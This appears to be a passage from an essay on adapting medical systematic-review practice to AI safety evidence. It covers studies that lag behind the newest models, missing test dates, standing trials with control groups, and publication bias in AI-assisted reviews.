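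Today's models could still be dangerous even if a review rated the evidence of harm as very low certainty. Doctors can respond to weak evidence that a drug works by not prescribing it. But weak evidence that a model has a dangerous ability is easily mistaken for evidence that it is safe, and companies have a commercial reason to make that mistake.

### Models replaced before the review is finished

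Medical reviewers take more than a year, on average, to publish a systematic review. The drug does not change in that time, but an AI developer may replace its model more than once.

Individual studies already lag behind the best available models. Gringras and Salahshoor examined papers that tested language models in medicine, law, coding, education and science, and compared the models using an index of general ability published by the research group Epoch AI. In the median paper, the best model tested was 10.45 points behind the best one publicly available at the time of testing, or about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The shortfall was growing by about 4 points a year.

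The size of that gap is uncertain because only 18% of the papers Gringras and Salahshoor could read in full gave the date of testing, and they had to estimate the other dates. Among 746 papers that gave a date, the median gap was 3.5 points. Researchers who reported the date may also have been more careful in other ways, including in their choice of model. Gringras and Salahshoor also did not test whether newer models would have changed any paper's result.

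Readers can easily miss the problem because the conclusions in about half of the abstracts were about "AI" in general instead of the models tested. Hong and colleagues avoided this by putting "mid-2025" in their title. A reviewer can at least rate indirectness properly if every study gives its date, model and settings.

Living reviews would shorten the delay between a study and its inclusion in a review, but they would not help if nobody tested the new models. Researchers could instead run a standing trial, with one protocol and one set of laboratory tasks, and add a group of participants for each major model. They would need to keep recruiting a control group without a model, because internet search also changes. That would be expensive, but each new result would be comparable with the last. After several rounds, reviewers could see whether novices' success rose with the models' general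 ability. If it did, they could make a cautious forecast for a model that nobody had yet tested on people.

Some questions also remain relevant after a model is replaced. For example, whether a training method reduces deception might have a similar answer across several generations of models, and reviewers could check this by comparing results for older and newer ones.

AI systems could speed up evidence reviews by searching for studies and extracting their results. But *Dead Science Walking* (2026) argues that AI systems that read the scientific literature inherit its publication bias. A system that read all 12 published knee-pain papers without error would still overrate the drug, as a human reviewer would, and users might trust its answer more because it had read every published paper.

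An AI system might be better than people at finding gaps if it had a list of planned studies. Software could do in minutes much of the checking that took Goldacre's team hours for each medical trial. But most AI safety experiments have no registered plan to check the reported results against.
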